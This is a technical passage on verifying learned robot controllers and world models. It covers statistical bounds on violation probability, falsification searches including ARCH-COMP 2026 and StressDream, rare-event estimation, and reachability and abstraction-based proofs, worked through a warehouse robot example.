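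N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 rollouts without a violation. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so N is about 3/q. Equivalently, N rollouts without a violation put the violation probability below about 3/N. The same arithmetic gave three million miles for the self-driving car.

This bound is one-sided, which suits safety verification because the danger is in underestimating the violation probability. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only δ/2 for the upper end, so with no violations it needs 3,688 rollouts to bring that end down to 0.001, even though its lower end is then 0.

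A test that allows no violations often rejects good controllers. Over 2,995 rollouts, a controller that fails once in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of rejection, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 26% chance. Engineers can instead allow one violation, which takes 4,742 rollouts, but they have to decide this before they look at the results.

### Intervals that miss more often than stated

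A 95% interval should contain the true probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The share of experiments in which it does is called the coverage. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence for every true probability. Many common intervals reach the stated confidence only on average across all probabilities between 0 and 1, so their coverage may be too low for a controller whose probability of satisfying the specification is close to 1.

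The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). Suppose the true violation probability is 0.001 and engineers run 1,000 rollouts. In 37% of such experiments, no violation occurs, and the formula gives an interval of width zero at p̂ = 1, as if a violation were impossible. The interval therefore covers the true value only about 63% of the time.

The Wilson score, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals are also unsound by this definition. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) listed the Wilson interval with a continuity correction as sound, but later that year the same three researchers, with Budde and Hartmanns, reported that its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Safety checks usually fall in that range, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice.

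Hoeffding's inequality is sound but wasteful. In one comparison with 50 runs and a stated confidence of 90%, its coverage was above 98% throughout.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A sound interval loses its guarantee if engineers let the results decide when to stop. Suppose the true violation probability is exactly 0.001. An engineer plans 2,995 rollouts and will approve the controller if none fails. If one fails, she extends the test to 4,742 rollouts and approves the controller if there has been no second violation. Either test alone would wrongly approve it about 5% of the time. Together they do so 7.6% of the time, because the second test gives the controller another chance to pass. Further extensions after a second or third violation would raise this figure again. (Testing many controllers on the same terms and keeping the best one causes a related problem.)

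The usual confidence intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, guarantee that for each N chosen in advance, the interval after N runs contains p with high probability. They do not guarantee that the intervals after 1, 2, 3 and more runs all contain p. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some values of p and any sufficiently strict confidence level, someone who checks after every run will, with probability 1, eventually see an interval that excludes p, though it may take a very long time.

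Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in the correctness arguments of six earlier papers. The algorithms in those papers use samples to estimate the transition probabilities of Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states and actions. They alternate between sampling and computing an interval, using the full error allowance for each interval, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

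A rule that stops at a chosen width sounds harmless, because it doesn't favour a pass or a failure. But the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so the rule tends to stop when the sample happens to look extreme. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in statistical model checkers in 2024 and found rules of this kind in widely used tools:

| Tool | Number of runs fixed in advance | Precision fixed in advance |
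| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Student's t: unsound | Student's t after every run: unsound |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson: sound | Clopper–Pearson after every run: unsound |
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson: sound | Wald after every run: unsound |
| FIG | Wilson, uncorrected: unsound | Student's t after every run: unsound |
| SBIP | Wald: unsound | Hoeffding: sound |
| Plasma Lab | Hoeffding: sound | Hoeffding: sound |
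| MODES (before the survey) | Hoeffding: sound | Chen's method: unproven |

In the survey, five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, compared with two of the ten that accept a fixed precision. The survey team has since changed MODES, which its members help to develop, to calculate the worst-case Clopper–Pearson number of runs in advance. Engineers who use another tool can calculate this number by hand, or export the counts and compute the interval themselves.

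Another sound option is to sample in two stages. The engineers first run a batch of rollouts and use part of the error allowance to get a rough range for p. They then calculate how many more rollouts they need for the least favourable value in that range.

### Wald's sequential test

Some tests do allow engineers to check after every rollout. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two violation probabilities, one that is unacceptable and one that is clearly good enough. In the warehouse these could be q₀ = 0.001 and q₁ = 0.0005. After n rollouts with v violations, the test computes how much better q₁ explains the results than q₀ does:

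Λ = (q₁/q₀)^v × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^(n − v)

Each passing rollout raises Λ by about 0.05%, and each violation halves it, cancelling the evidence from about 1,385 passing rollouts. The engineers approve the controller if Λ reaches 20, reject it if Λ falls to 1/20, and otherwise run another rollout. With no violations, they approve it after 5,987 rollouts.

Λ can be checked repeatedly because it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each rollout at odds that would be fair if the violation probability were q₀. In a fair game, the probability that she ever multiplies her starting money by 20 is at most 1/20, however long she plays. This result, Ville's inequality, covers all the checks at once, so a controller with a violation probability of 0.001 or more has at most a 5% chance of approval. By the same argument in reverse, a controller with a violation probability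 of 0.0005 or less has at most a 5% chance of rejection.

The indifference region runs from 0.0005 to 0.001. If the true probability falls within it, the test may give either answer. Budde and colleagues regard the test as sound if engineers accept this region as its margin of error, like the ε in an estimate. A narrower region lets the test distinguish closer probabilities but makes it take longer.

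A test with a fixed number of rollouts and the same two 5% limits would need about 31,400 rollouts and would approve the controller if there were at most 22 violations. By Wald's approximate formulas, the sequential test needs an average of about 17,700 rollouts if the violation probability is 0.0005, and about 14,000 if it is 0.001. The average peaks at about 26,000 inside the indifference region, and a single run of the sequential test can need more rollouts than the fixed test. The sequential test saves the most rollouts on clearly bad controllers, because a few early violations are enough to reject them.

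Engineers can use the test only to decide which side of the threshold the controller is on. If they also want an interval for p, they can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a stated probability that all of them contain p. Kueffner and colleagues describe several, the simplest of which divides the error allowance among checks planned in advance. If a 5% allowance is divided equally among five checks, engineers need 4,603 rollouts without a violation to conclude that the violation probability is below 0.001, compared with 2,995 for a single check at 5%.

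Another kind of interval lets the gambler revise her bets as results come in and has her bet against every possible violation probability at once. The interval contains the probabilities against which she has not yet multiplied her money by 20. If she starts by weighting all probabilities equally and no rollout fails, excluding a violation probability of 0.001 takes about 12,400 rollouts. The number is this high because the interval remains valid whenever engineers stop. Different starting weights would lower it.

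Kueffner and colleagues report that, on Markov decision processes, their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. The software must estimate many transition probabilities in that setting, and the reduction reflects improvements to the algorithm as well as to the intervals. Engineers who only count passes and failures have no reason to expect a similar reduction.

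### Pass rates and margins

Robustness values distinguish a violation of 1 cm from a collision, whereas a pass rate counts both as failures. But a thousand of these values have to be summarized, and which controller looks safer can depend on the summary used.

Suppose controller A passes workers closely but consistently, while controller B usually gives them much more room. Engineers run 1,000 rollouts of each and check only the distance rule:

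| Controller | Rollouts at each robustness value |
| --- | --- |
| A | 950 at 0.3 m, 48 at 0.02 m, 2 at −0.05 m |
| B | 950 at 1.0 m, 46 at 0.3 m, 4 at −0.4 m |

| Summary | A | B | Better controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of rollouts that pass | 99.8% | 99.6% | A |
| Mean value | 0.29 m | 0.96 m | B |
| Worst observed value | −0.05 m | −0.4 m | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.02 m | 0.24 m | B |
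| Mean of the worst 0.5% | −0.01 m | −0.26 m | A |

B has the higher mean because it leaves more room in ordinary encounters, which has little to do with injuries. B's violations bring the robot to within 10 cm of a worker, whereas A's leave 45 cm. The worst observed value reflects this difference, but it comes from a single rollout and can only fall as engineers run more, so it puts controllers they have tested more thoroughly at a disadvantage.

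The tail average (conditional value-at-risk) ranks the controllers differently depending on the size of the tail. The worst 5% of B's rollouts mostly pass comfortably, so averaging over them obscures the four dangerous ones. The tail average is informative about violations only when the tail is about as small as the violation probability.

A's higher pass rate is also more sensitive to errors in the world model's distance estimates. In 48 of A's rollouts the margin is only 2 cm, so if the model overestimated distances by 3 cm, A's pass rate would fall to 95% while B's would stay at 99.6%.

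A thousand rollouts are also too few to establish that A violates the rule less often than B. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the violation probability are 0.02% to 0.72% for A and 0.11% to 1.02% for B, and they overlap over most of their range.

Estimates of mean robustness also need confidence bounds, and the textbook bounds are no more reliable for means than for probabilities. Budde and colleagues tested the usual normal-based 95% interval on average rewards in 44 benchmark problems, using 1,000 runs for each interval. Coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 of them. In a small example where a rare, very large outcome dominates the average, coverage was only 39%. A rare disaster could distort the mean robustness value in the same way.

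Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, propose a sound alternative based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For any threshold x, let F(x) be the true share of rollouts with a value of at most x, and F̂(x) the observed share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

at every threshold simultaneously. To get the lowest tail average consistent with the data, engineers move a share Δ of the rollouts from the top of the distribution to the worst possible value. The band also covers the pass rate, the mean (if the value has known limits) and the quantiles, without any need to divide the error allowance among them. Engineers can even choose the size of the tail after seeing the results.

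The method assumes nonnegative values. The distance rule's value can't be below −0.5 m, so adding 0.5 m to every value meets this condition.

With 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, Δ is 4.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5% tail itself. The lower bound on the mean of the worst 5% is −0.43 m for A and −0.44 m for B, so the bounds rule out very little. If 100,000 rollouts of each controller gave the same proportions of outcomes, Δ would fall to 0.43 points. The tail average would then be between −0.03 m and 0.04 m for A and above 0.17 m for B, so B's would be clearly higher. But Δ would still be nearly as large as the 0.5% tail in which A looks better.

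The inequality gives loose bounds on small tail probabilities because it allows the same margin of error across the whole distribution, whereas Clopper–Pearson intervals narrow near 0 and 1. For a strict requirement such as the warehouse operator's, engineers can learn more from the same rollouts by counting violations at two thresholds, for example below 0.5 m and below 0.2 m. With a 2.5% error probability for each count, 3,688 rollouts without a violation would support the 0.001 limit at 0.5 m. If a few rollouts came closer than 0.5 m but none came closer than 0.2 m, the same data would still support the 0.001 limit for the more dangerous approaches below 0.2 m.

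## Searching for violations and estimating rare ones

If a controller endangers a worker in one rollout in a million, a test of 3,688 random rollouts will almost certainly contain no violation, and engineers will have no failure to study or fix. Falsification looks for violations by choosing rollouts deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) distinguishes falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely violation and estimating how probable a violation is.

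### One search, step by step

With a deterministic controller, the start state, any added disturbances and the random numbers drawn by the world model fully determine a rollout. If x denotes all these inputs together and ρ(x) is the rollout's robustness value, falsification minimises ρ(x) and stops when it finds a negative value.

For the warehouse rollout, let x be the worker's movement in each half second, in metres, with positive numbers meaning away from the robot. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot's speeds stay as they were, although a real controller would brake harder as the gap shrank. An optimiser proposes values for x, the model runs, the software computes the distance rule's robustness value, and the optimiser uses the result to choose the next x:

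| Run | Worker's movements (m) | Smallest distance (m) | Robustness value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0, −0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0, 0, −0.4, 0, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, −0.4, −0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Run 1 is the original rollout. Run 2 moves the worker away and raises the value, so the optimiser tries the opposite direction in run 3. Run 4 keeps the change from run 3, adds another and breaks the rule. The engineers save x so they can reproduce the violation.

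The example uses the distance rule alone because the slowing rule determines the whole requirement's value in the original rollout. Small changes in distance would leave that value unchanged, so the optimiser could not detect them. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy that measures each variable separately and has the algorithm choose which one to minimise at each iteration.

An unconstrained optimiser would make the worker leap two metres in half a second. To prevent this, engineers can restrict the range of x or reward likely inputs as well as low robustness. If the five movements are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, then in the most likely violation the worker drifts about 6 cm towards the robot every half second, and the distance falls just below 0.5 m at the end. This violation is very different from run 4.

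### Ways to choose the next rollout

Random search doesn't use the robustness values of earlier runs, so misleading values don't affect it. It is also easy to run in parallel, but it needs about 1/P rollouts on average to find a violation that occurs with probability P per rollout.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the robustness values seen so far. The surrogate predicts robustness at untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm next tries an input where predicted robustness is low or uncertainty is high. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses such a surrogate for all three of the survey's tasks. The approach suits slow rollouts with a few dozen inputs at most. A surrogate for the million random numbers behind one generated video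 would need far more data than anyone could collect.

A learned world model is usually differentiable. If the controller and the predicates are too, a gradient method can compute how each entry of x affects a smoothed robustness value and change all the entries at once. The amount of computation per step hardly depends on the number of inputs. But the search can stop at a local minimum, and gradients through a long rollout may vanish or explode.

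Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) explains that it treats falsification as a Markov decision process and looks for the most likely failure under a given probability model. An adversary observes the situation at each step and picks a disturbance, such as a step by the worker. It is rewarded for causing a violation and penalized for each unlikely disturbance. Because the adversary can react, it can learn to move the worker only after the robot has committed to a turn. Training takes many rollouts. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. Engineers who repair that failure may leave others in place.

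### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining software and physics. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the results of eight falsification tools and a random baseline. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The entries below are successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those trials in brackets:

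| Requirement | Random | Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, the car stays below speed 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Timed rule about gaps in a five-car convoy | 10 (37) | 10 (32) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |

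Random search did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Excluding a set of synthetic benchmarks, it found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 24 requirements with a fixed input format, and failed in all ten for only five.

CRLFal, a newcomer, found violations in 158 of 160 trials on the 16 requirements it attempted. It rewards the adversary at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation, whereas ordinary robustness gives one number for the whole run. GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose inputs. It broke the first rule on its first simulation in every trial, but full throttle is an obvious guess, and GPT-5 may have recognised the benchmarks, which have been public for years, because the prompts kept their signal names.

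Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner of the competition. Ψ-TaLiRo had to divide one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, while some other teams tuned their tools for each requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures also date from 2025. None of the eight tools differentiates through the system it tests, so the competition provides no evidence about gradient methods.

### StressDream

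*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) applies gradients to video world models. These are diffusion models, which turn a block of Gaussian noise into a video in 50 steps. For a given camera history and sequence of actions, the initial noise determines the video, so it serves as x. This noise has 921,600 entries in the driving model and 57,600 in the manipulation model.

The user describes a failure in words, such as "a collision occurs". StressDream then repeats four steps:

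1. The world model generates a video from the current noise.
2. A vision-language model answers whether the video shows the event, and the software takes the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the score.
3. The software computes how changes in the video would raise the score, and uses this as an approximate gradient for the noise.
4. It adjusts the noise while penalising values that would be atypical of Gaussian noise.

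The approximation in step 3 avoids differentiating through all 50 generation steps. For the manipulation model, Seo and colleagues could also compute the full gradient, but it did not raise the score.

Step 4 shows why rewarding likely inputs is not enough in high dimensions. The most likely noise vector is all zeros, but a random draw almost never comes near it. For the driving model, draws have lengths of about √921,600 = 960, with a standard deviation of 0.7. StressDream therefore keeps the length close to 960, and it also penalises correlations and repeating patterns in the noise.

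The first test used a simulated car whose steering command reverses with probability 0.2 at each step. Seo and colleagues labelled 5,000 combinations of start state and actions by whether the car could enter a forbidden circle, simulating each one 10,000 times with the true dynamics. StressDream detected more of the dangerous cases than best-of-10 sampling, which generates 10 ordinary videos and keeps the one closest to the failure. Without the plausibility penalties, the search also produced crashes in cases where none was possible.

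The driving experiments used 100 scenes with events such as a pedestrian crossing, and another 200 from shortly before a collision. Independent vision-language models rated 20 steps of StressDream as matching the descriptions better than best-of-N with the same number of videos. On five rare events, even 40 random videos did not do as well as 20 steered ones. The steered videos lost some quality in the later steps, but less than without the penalties.

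The manipulation test set was 100 real failures, such as spilling coffee beans from an open bag, across six tasks. Steering raised the share of failures that the model predicted from 54% to 94%, as judged by people who watched the videos. The steered model also predicted failure in some runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that those runs may have been risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible, but the rate of false alarms is unknown because only the simulated car has a ground truth for what could have happened.

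StressDream's targets are text descriptions, so it cannot search for conditions that an STL formula can express, such as "closer than 0.5 m" or "still fast after one second". But the method does not require text. In the car test, the score was a numerical safety margin, and a rollout failed if its lowest margin fell below zero, which is the same criterion STL uses for an "always" rule. A differentiable distance predicate could supply the score for a video model if someone could make one accurate enough.

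The search is also slow. Twenty steps with the driving model take about half an hour on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The method can only reach outcomes the model has learned. When Seo and colleagues steered a version of the driving model trained on data without collisions, the other car disappeared instead of crashing.

### Why plain sampling fails for rare violations

StressDream shows that the model can produce a failure, but gives no estimate of how often it would. If engineers simply count the violations in N random rollouts, and the true violation probability is P, the relative standard error of their estimate is

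√((1 − P)/(N P)) ≈ 1/√(N P)

For an error of 10%, N P must be 100, so the engineers need to see about 100 violations. With P = 0.000001, that takes 100 million rollouts, which would occupy a single processor for 190 years even at one minute per video. This 10% is one standard deviation. To be within 10% in 95% of experiments, they would need about 384 million rollouts.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations common and then corrects for having done so. Engineers draw x from a proposal density r(x), under which dangerous inputs are more frequent than under the model's own density p(x). They weight each violation by how much rarer it really is:

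P̂ = (1/N) Σ v(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)

Here v(xᵢ) is 1 if rollout i violates the specification and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as r(x) is positive wherever a violation is possible.

Suppose a violation occurs when the worker's sideways step, a standard Gaussian variable, exceeds 4.75. The probability of this is about one in a million. If the engineers draw the step from a Gaussian centred on 4.75 instead of 0, half the rollouts are violations, each with a tiny weight. About 540 rollouts then give a 10% standard error.

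If the worker can step into the robot's path from either side, values below −4.75 are violations too, and the true probability doubles. But the shifted proposal almost never produces a step from the other side, so the engineers still estimate one in a million, with a narrow confidence interval and no sign of the error in the data. A proposal built around the single failure that a falsifier found is likely to have this fault. A safer approach is to combine proposals for several failures and draw a tenth of the rollouts from the original distribution, which guarantees that no weight exceeds 10.

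Long rollouts can make the estimate unreliable even when the proposal covers every failure, because each rollout's weight is a product over all its random draws. If engineers shift one Gaussian variable by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 5. Weights then routinely differ by factors of more than 100, and a few rollouts dominate the estimate. Engineers cannot reweight StressDream's videos, because nobody knows the density with which its optimiser produces a given block of noise.

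### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare violation through a series of less rare events. For the distance rule, engineers could set six levels of closest approach, the last at 0.5 m, so that a rollout at one level has a 0.1 probability of reaching the next. The violation probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The engineers start with 5,400 rollouts. About 540 reach the first level, and the software saves the complete state of each at that moment, including the model's memory and the controller's. It then starts 5,400 new rollouts from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh noise, and counts how many reach the second level. After six rounds, the engineers multiply the six observed fractions of rollouts that reached the next level.

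If the rounds were independent, the squared relative error would be about 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 5,400) = 0.01, giving the same 10% relative standard error as before. This takes 32,400 partial rollouts in total, roughly 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

Splitting requires no proposal density, but the levels must measure progress towards a violation. If most violations happen when a worker suddenly steps out from behind a shelf while the robot is still far from anyone, the rollouts that pass the early levels are the wrong ones to copy. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. The rounds are also not independent, because thousands of late rollouts may descend from a few early ones. Repeating the whole procedure and comparing the results gives a more reliable error estimate than the formula.

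The model must also allow a restart with fresh noise. This is simple for a model like Dreamer, which samples at every step. It does not work partway through a video whose frames all come from one initial block of noise, because the restart would reproduce the same ending.

Either method may give a precise estimate of a probability that comes largely from the model's assumptions. Few training sets contain a one-in-a-million event, so its estimated probability depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance as the Gaussian would make a step beyond 4.75 standard deviations about 800 times more likely.

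### When a search succeeds and when it fails

A violation found in a world model may be a false counterexample, meaning the real system would not reproduce it. Falsification is especially prone to this because an optimiser minimising robustness will exploit any region where the model wrongly predicts danger. A controller trained in the model may similarly exploit errors that favour it.

Engineers therefore need to replay each violation in a conventional simulator, a separately trained world model or a controlled physical test. The latent noise has no meaning outside the original model, so they have to translate it into conditions such as the worker's path and the robot's start position, then let the controller react afresh. ARIsTEO, one of the competition's tools, has such a check built in. It searches a fast surrogate for violations, repeats each one on the original system, and uses the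 spurious ones to improve the surrogate. Replaying can also fail for trivial reasons. Khandait and colleagues' validator rejected some ARIsTEO inputs because rounding in the results file had raised a throttle angle from just under the limit of 61.2 degrees to the limit itself.

A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. In the competition, random search failed to break the 120 speed limit in 15,000 attempts, while CRLFal needed about 31 attempts per trial to break it. The random runs still give a statistical upper bound of about 0.02% on the share of inputs that violate the limit. A guided search gives no such bound because its runs are not independent draws from a stated distribution.

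One tool in the competition, Part-X, computed 95% confidence bounds on the share of inputs that violate each requirement. For one convoy requirement, it found no violations and gave an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal and another tool, ForeSee, each found violations in eight of ten trials. For a requirement about second gear, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten trials. Random search took 74 simulations on average to find a violation of that requirement, which suggests over 1% of inputs violate it.

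To conclude that no violation exists, engineers need a coverage argument, which shows that every untested input is close enough to a tested one to be safe. Suppose the smallest distance in the warehouse can't change by more than the total change in the worker's five movements, each of which lies between −0.7 and 0.7 m. If a rollout has a margin of 0.4 m, every input whose movements differ from its own by less than 0.4 m in total is also safe. A grid of 9⁵, or 59,049, rollouts would cover every possibility if each kept that margin. With ten movements, the grid would need 18¹⁰ rollouts, about 3.6 trillion.

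## Proofs that cover every behaviour of a learned model

The grid of 59,049 rollouts worked because each rollout also determined whether every nearby input satisfied the specification. Exhaustive verification extends this idea by computing with whole sets of states instead of samples. Reachability analysis follows one set forward through the model and suits models with bounded noise. Finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and bounds the probability of moving from one cell to another, so it can also handle Gaussian noise.

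### Following a set of states

Suppose engineers know only that the robot starts between 2.9 and 3.1 m from the worker. A reachability tool computes an interval that contains the distance after one step for every start in that range, every command the controller would give and every disturbance the model allows. It then repeats the calculation from the new interval. The exact set of reachable states usually has an awkward shape, so the tool encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. This over-approximation contains every state a rollout can reach, and perhaps some that none can, so if all the enclosed states are safe, every rollout is safe.

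Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a neural network's outputs over a box of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, their sum lies between 0 and 2. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the interval from −2 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1. A verification tool computes such an interval for every unit in every layer.

The result can be far too cautious, as Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, show with a tiny recurrent network. At each step it receives two new inputs between 0 and 1 and updates a memory z, which starts at 0:

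y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic therefore allows y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1, and the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound on z | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| True value of z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

y₁ never exceeds y₂, because y₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is 1 as well. Interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as independent although they share their inputs, and it carries the error into the next step. A tool that uses interval arithmetic can prove z ≤ 2 at step 2 but not at step 3.

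### STL on sets

*Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto) evaluates STL formulas on enclosures. A predicate is true if it holds for every state in the enclosure, false if it holds for none, and uncertain otherwise. The operators then combine three values instead of two. For example, an "always" formula is uncertain if the condition inside it is uncertain at some moment and never false.

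In the warehouse, suppose the true distance always stays within 0.1 m of the original rollout's, but the tool multiplies this half-width by 1.5 at each step:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure (m) | 2.90–3.10 | 2.25–2.55 | 1.57–2.03 | 0.86–1.54 | 0.39–1.41 | 0.64–2.16 |
| distance ≥ 0.5 m | true | true | true | true | uncertain | true |

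The tool returns "uncertain" for the distance rule, although every rollout satisfies it. The engineers can split the start range at 3.0 m and run the tool on each half. The two enclosures at 2.0 s are then 0.59–1.11 m and 0.69–1.21 m, which proves the rule for the whole start range.

Splitting works less well over longer horizons. After 16 steps, the length of Dreamer's imagined trajectories, the same growth turns a half-width of 0.1 m into 66 m. Keeping it below 0.4 m would take 165 pieces for one variable, and more than 100 billion for five variables that behave the same way.

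Using sets of states can also make "eventually" properties inconclusive. Suppose every rollout slows down in time, some only at 1.5 s and others only at 2.0 s. The enclosure contains both slow and fast states at both times, so "slow within a second" is uncertain even though no rollout violates it.

Besset and colleagues record which enclosures made the verdict uncertain and recompute only those. In their example, this was seven times faster than refining without that information.

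They also derive probabilities from reachable sets. If a set of parameter values has probability c, and the formula is true on the enclosures computed for that set, the satisfaction probability is at least c. They tried this on a car driven by a neural network, with Gaussian uncertainty in how the steering and throttle respond. One set of parameters gave a guaranteed probability of at least 0.853, while random simulation gave about 0.98. The lower bound also depends on how crude the enclosures are and which set was chosen, so an engineer who needs 0.95 can't conclude from it that the controller is inadequate.

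In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu avoid neural dynamics models because over-approximation errors accumulate in them. Their program, VELM, searches for formulas made of arithmetic, sines and cosines that fit the recorded transitions. For a cart that balances a pole, it found that the new position is the old one plus 0.02 times the speed, and it found longer formulas for the other variables. VELM adds an error band wide enough to cover every recorded transition and proves safety for a simplified controller. A shield then replaces any action of the neural controller that might take the system outside the states covered by the proof. This approach makes long horizons feasible, but only where a short formula describes the dynamics well.

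### Exact encodings and unlimited horizons

Hosseini and colleagues encode the network exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program. Each ReLU unit has two linear cases, and a binary variable records which one applies. A solver looks for a combination of cases in which the specification fails, and if there is none, the specification holds. If the case is unknown for n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and every time step adds another copy of the network. The software therefore runs fast bound propagation first to settle as many units as it can. In the example above, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU in y₂ returns its input unchanged and the solver can ignore it.

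They tested this on simulated control tasks with hand-written dynamics and recurrent controllers. In the lunar lander task, the controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the specification limited the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. With a limit of 9 degrees, the run times in seconds were:

| Steps | Earlier method that unrolls the network | Exact encoding alone | Exact encoding with bound propagation |
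| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

The paper describes the gain over the exact encoding alone as about an order of magnitude at larger horizons. At ten steps, its figures for the three tilt limits give a factor of 3.5 to 4.

An inductive invariant can sometimes prove that a robot will always keep its distance, which no finite rollout can establish. The invariant is a set of states that contains every start state and that the system cannot leave in one step. The system therefore never leaves the set, so a rule that holds throughout the set holds forever. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the software proved in under 12 s that a pole on a cart stays balanced indefinitely. A controller with one layer of 32 units was harder to verify, and two of its four checks hit the time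 limit of 10,000 s. The team also proved that no algorithm can settle every specification over unlimited time, so the software may return "unknown". The software's proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the tasks, whose real equations contain sines and cosines.

To refute an "eventually" property, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and could therefore loop forever. As printed, their algorithm only checks whether the sets of possible states at two different steps overlap, which is not enough. Suppose a robot starts anywhere between 0 and 5 m along an aisle, advances 1 m per step and must eventually pass 10 m. After one step it is somewhere between 1 and 6 m. This range overlaps the starting range, so the algorithm would report a violation, although every run passes 10 m. The search must instead check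 that a single run visits the same state twice. The negative results for "eventually" in the paper's pendulum experiment are reliable only if the code does this.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Gaussian noise would make the reachable set unbounded after one step, so finite abstraction bounds probabilities instead.

Engineers first divide the state space into cells along the specification's thresholds, so that no cell straddles 0.5 m or 2 m. For each pair of cells, they compute the lowest and highest probability, over all states in the first cell, of moving to the second in one step. The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model whose transition probabilities are intervals.

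Suppose the world model predicts the next distance as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and a bounding tool shows that the predicted mean lies between 0.877 and 0.965 m for every state in a certain cell. The probability that the next distance is below 0.5 m falls as the mean rises, from just under 0.03 at 0.877 m to just over 0.01 at 0.965 m. The interval for the probability of entering the unsafe cell is therefore [0.01, 0.03].

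If the same interval applies in every safe cell, the probability of staying safe for one step lies between 0.97 and 0.99. For two steps the bounds are 0.97² and 0.99², or 0.9409 and 0.9801, and for 100 steps they are about 0.048 and 0.366. A small uncertainty at each step can therefore produce a wide interval over a whole run, even when every calculation is correct.

When the cells have different intervals, software computes the bounds backwards from the horizon. At the horizon, the lower bound L₀ is 1 in a safe cell and 0 in the unsafe one, which a run never leaves. With k + 1 steps to go, the lower bound for cell c is

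Lₖ₊₁(c) = min over permitted γ of Σ γ(c′) Lₖ(c′)

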